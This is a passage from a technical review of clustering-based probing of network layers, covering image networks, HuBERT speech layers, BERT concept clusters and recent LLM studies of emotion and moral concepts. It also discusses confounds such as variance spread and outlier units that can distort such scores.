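All the rankings so far use photographs from ImageNet, the collection the networks were trained on. Laina and colleagues repeated the procedure for four networks on Places-365, a collection of photographs of places, with new clusters and new probes. With K = 1,000, DeepCluster-v2 scored 58.3, SwAV 58.0, SeLa-v2 56.7 and MoCo-v2 54.8. The order was the same as on ImageNet, except that SwAV and SeLa-v2 were swapped. The test didn't include MoCo-v3, OBoW or DINO, so it can't confirm the more surprising parts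 of the ranking.

A stricter test applied the same ImageNet clusters and probes to ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that deliberately breaks the usual links between objects and their surroundings. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2, and from 46.9% to 12.2% for OBoW, which dropped from third of six networks to last. OBoW's clusters may depend more on an object's surroundings. The networks that supplied the labels may also have made more mistakes on the unusual photographs, but the labels were the same for every network tested, so those mistakes alone wouldn't explain why OBoW fell furthest.

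### Layers of speech models

Laina and colleagues used only the final features of each network, so they did not compare layers. For the transformers, these features were a single 768-number vector from the last layer. Other researchers have compared layers more simply, by clustering each layer's activations and measuring how well the clusters agree with one set of known labels. If every input has exactly one label, this requires no probe, because counting how often each cluster occurs with each label gives the mutual information directly.

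*HuBERT* (2021) used this procedure to choose a layer. HuBERT is a speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting the cluster numbers of short stretches of sound that it can't hear. The first version predicted clusters of MFCCs, a standard set of 39 measurements of the sound. The second predicted clusters of the first version's activations. Good clusters should correspond to phones, the individual sounds of speech, and the paper measures this in two ways. Phone purity is the accuracy one would get by transcribing each cluster as its most common phone. Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is

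I(C; Y)/H(Y),

where C is the cluster and Y the phone, so it is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that the cluster number removes.

The next table compares the PNMI of each set of clusters with its usefulness as a training target. To measure usefulness, the team trained a new model to predict each set of clusters, tuned it on ten hours of transcribed speech and calculated the percentage of words it got wrong.

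| Source of the clusters | K | PNMI | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound measurements | 50 | 0.227 | 18.7 |
| Sound measurements | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9 |
| Sound measurements | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4 |
| First version, layer 6 | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9 |
| Second version, layer 9 | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8 |

At K = 500, clusters with a higher PNMI were better training targets, which is evidence that agreement with labels can reflect something useful about a layer. K has to stay fixed because, in the first three rows, PNMI rose with the number of clusters but the error rate did not consistently fall. In a separate test on layer 6 of the first version, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI from 0.575 to 0.686, a bigger gain than going from the first version to the second. Starting K-means from different points changed PNMI much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.012 over ten runs.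 Phone purity also tends to rise with K and, like PNMI, would reach 100% if every stretch of sound had its own cluster.

The best layers differed between the two versions, which have 12 transformer layers each. According to the summary in *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision* (2021), the mutual information was much higher in layers 5 to 8 of the first version, and in layers 5 to 12 of the second, than in the others. In the first version, the quality of the clusters fell sharply in the last few layers. *HuBERT* suggests that these layers were learning to reproduce the poor clusters the model had to predict. If so, the fall reflects the training target and is weak evidence about how deep layers process speech in general.

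*An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) compared HuBERT models built from transformers with ones built from Mamba, an alternative architecture. In most of the models, phone purity peaked in the middle or late layers, then sometimes fell slightly. One Mamba model had a slightly higher peak than the corresponding transformer but was worse at recognising speech after tuning, so purity is only a rough guide to performance.

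### Layers of text models

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles into 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT. Their method starts with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its words had that label. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other type of label matched more than 10%.

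These figures underestimate how meaningful the clusters are. Annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the same layer (87%) to be meaningful, although they could invent a label after seeing a cluster, which is an easier test than matching a label fixed in advance. Many of the clusters were finer than the standard labels. For example, BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, whereas both have the standard label "cardinal number". Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the match rate from 30% to 50%.

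The best-fitting kind of label changed with depth. Clusters of words that shared a string of letters were most common in the input embeddings, and groupings by dictionary meaning matched best there and in the lower layers. Parts of speech and grammatical roles matched best in the middle and higher layers, where the vectors contain more information about context. The part-of-speech labels came from a classifier built on BERT, so its mistakes may resemble BERT's own groupings, which would inflate the agreement.

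*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to seven models with 12 layers each. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched some label ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R. This doesn't mean XLM-R's representation is the most meaningful, because many of its clusters are just words with letters in common, a result of the model covering many languages and cutting words into smaller pieces. XLNet had fewer matches than BERT but did better on a standard set of language tasks.

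A cluster can also match a simple label because it groups inputs by a more abstract property. Over 98% of the clusters that matched on capital letters were clusters of names, so they could have matched only because they group names together.

Sajjad and colleagues found that combinations of three labels could explain most of the clusters that matched no single label. One such cluster mixed the names of countries and cities with related adjectives. A quantised reverse probe uses all the labels at once, so it could have accounted for many of these clusters without a separate search for combinations.

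### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers seem to have adopted the full method of quantised reverse probing, and it has no well-known applications to recent image networks or large language models. Recent studies use parts of it, usually by clustering activations and comparing the clusters with one set of labels.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They clustered the words at every layer with K-means, setting K to the number of categories in each dataset. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Part of this gain must come from choosing the best of many layers on the same words used to score it. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models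 a hundred times its size.

They also followed OLMo-7B through 57 stages of its training. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps. Over the next 400,000 steps, AMI rose slowly and the highest-scoring layer moved from layer 29 to layer 23, so the architecture alone does not determine which layer scores highest.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) applied the same approach to seven models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one of 28 labels, such as fear, nervousness or neutral. With K = 28, each model's AMI peaked at between 0.171 and 0.213, about three-quarters of the way through the network or later. Comments with different labels from the same family of emotions, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families.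 With K = 2, the clusters mostly separated positive emotions from negative ones.

The results depended heavily on how the team obtained the activations. The table gives the highest AMI at any layer for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B.

| Text given to the model | Activations used | Highest AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | One vector per comment | 0.106 |
| Comment with a request to name the emotion | Last position | 0.171 |
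| Comment with a request to name the emotion | Average over the comment | 0.045 |
| Comment with a request to name the emotion | Average over the whole prompt | 0.042 |

Changing the position changed the score by about 0.13, three times the gap between the best and worst of the seven models. For a language model, holding the inputs fixed therefore also means fixing the prompt's wording and the position. Requesting the emotion may also change what the score measures. At the last position, the model is about to answer, so the clusters could reflect the answer it is preparing as well as its reading of the comment.

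The layers contained information about the emotions despite the low agreement. Linear forward probes at the same layers predicted the 28 emotions with a macro F1 score of 0.36 to 0.40. This score runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common emotions equally. The uneven labels may also have lowered the AMI, because about 35% of the comments were neutral and K-means tends to split such a large category into several clusters.

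*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a more extreme case when it clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral statements. The labels were the few basic types of moral concern in moral foundations theory. Supervised probes separated the types almost perfectly, yet the AMI did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. The procedure chose between two and eight clusters. Too few clusters would limit the score, but not by nearly this much. With six equally common types, even two clusters containing three whole types each would score 0.56. The types are therefore easy to read from the layer but account for little of how K-means divides it.

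Other recent studies differ more from the original method. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) measures the mutual information between 47 types of texture and 47 clusters in five layers of 12 image networks, and corrects the estimates for the bias from having few images per cluster. *ConceptTracer* (2026) measures normalised mutual information between labels and single units, without clustering. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) clusters every layer with the same K, but compares the clusters with those of the network's first layer. Its score measures how much the grouping has changed with depth, and doesn't involve human labels.

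### Other reasons for a score to change between layers

Layers differ in more than the meaning of their activations. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) describe layers by how much they compress the input, the geometry of their activations, and how little those activations change when the input changes slightly. They found that middle layers often provide better features for other tasks than the last layer. Differences in compression, geometry or sensitivity to the input could raise or lower a quantised score, even if a forward probe could read the labelled property equally well from every layer.

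The spread of variance can have a large effect on the score. Suppose photographs differ in the shape of the object and in the lighting, all four combinations are equally common, and only shape has a label. In one layer, the first unit is 2 or −2 depending on the shape, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the lighting. K-means with K = 2 separates the photographs by shape, so the score is 1 bit. In the next layer, the first unit is 1 or −1 and the second is 2 or −2. K-means now separates the photographs by lighting, and the score falls to 0, although both layers store the same information. With K = 4, both layers would score 1 bit.

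Outlier units can have the same effect. If one unit in a layer of 768 has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, that unit accounts for 93% of the total. With 100 clusters, K-means would mainly divide that unit's range into intervals. If only the middle layers had such a unit, the score would probably dip there and recover later, even if nothing else had changed. Rescaling each unit to the same variance prevents this, but scaling each activation vector to length 1, as Iyer and colleagues did, doesn't make the units' variances equal.

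The number of independent properties a layer stores can limit how well its clusters match any one of them. Four clusters can carry at most 2 bits of information. If a layer stores two independent yes-or-no properties, each can score 1 bit. If it stores ten, their scores can't add up to more than 2 bits, so the average is at most 0.2 bits, however clearly the layer encodes each one. A later layer that kept more information about the input could therefore agree less with any single set of labels. A quantised reverse probe with labels for all ten properties is less vulnerable to this, because it could still reach 2 bits. The number of units makes no difference by itself, since duplicating every unit would double all the squared distances and leave the clusters unchanged.

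To test for such effects, a researcher can repeat the comparison with several values of K, with and without rescaling, and after removing the first few principal components. Forward probes on the same layers show whether the labelled property has become harder to decode or has only lost its influence on the clusters. An untrained copy of the network shows how much the score varies with depth because of the architecture alone.
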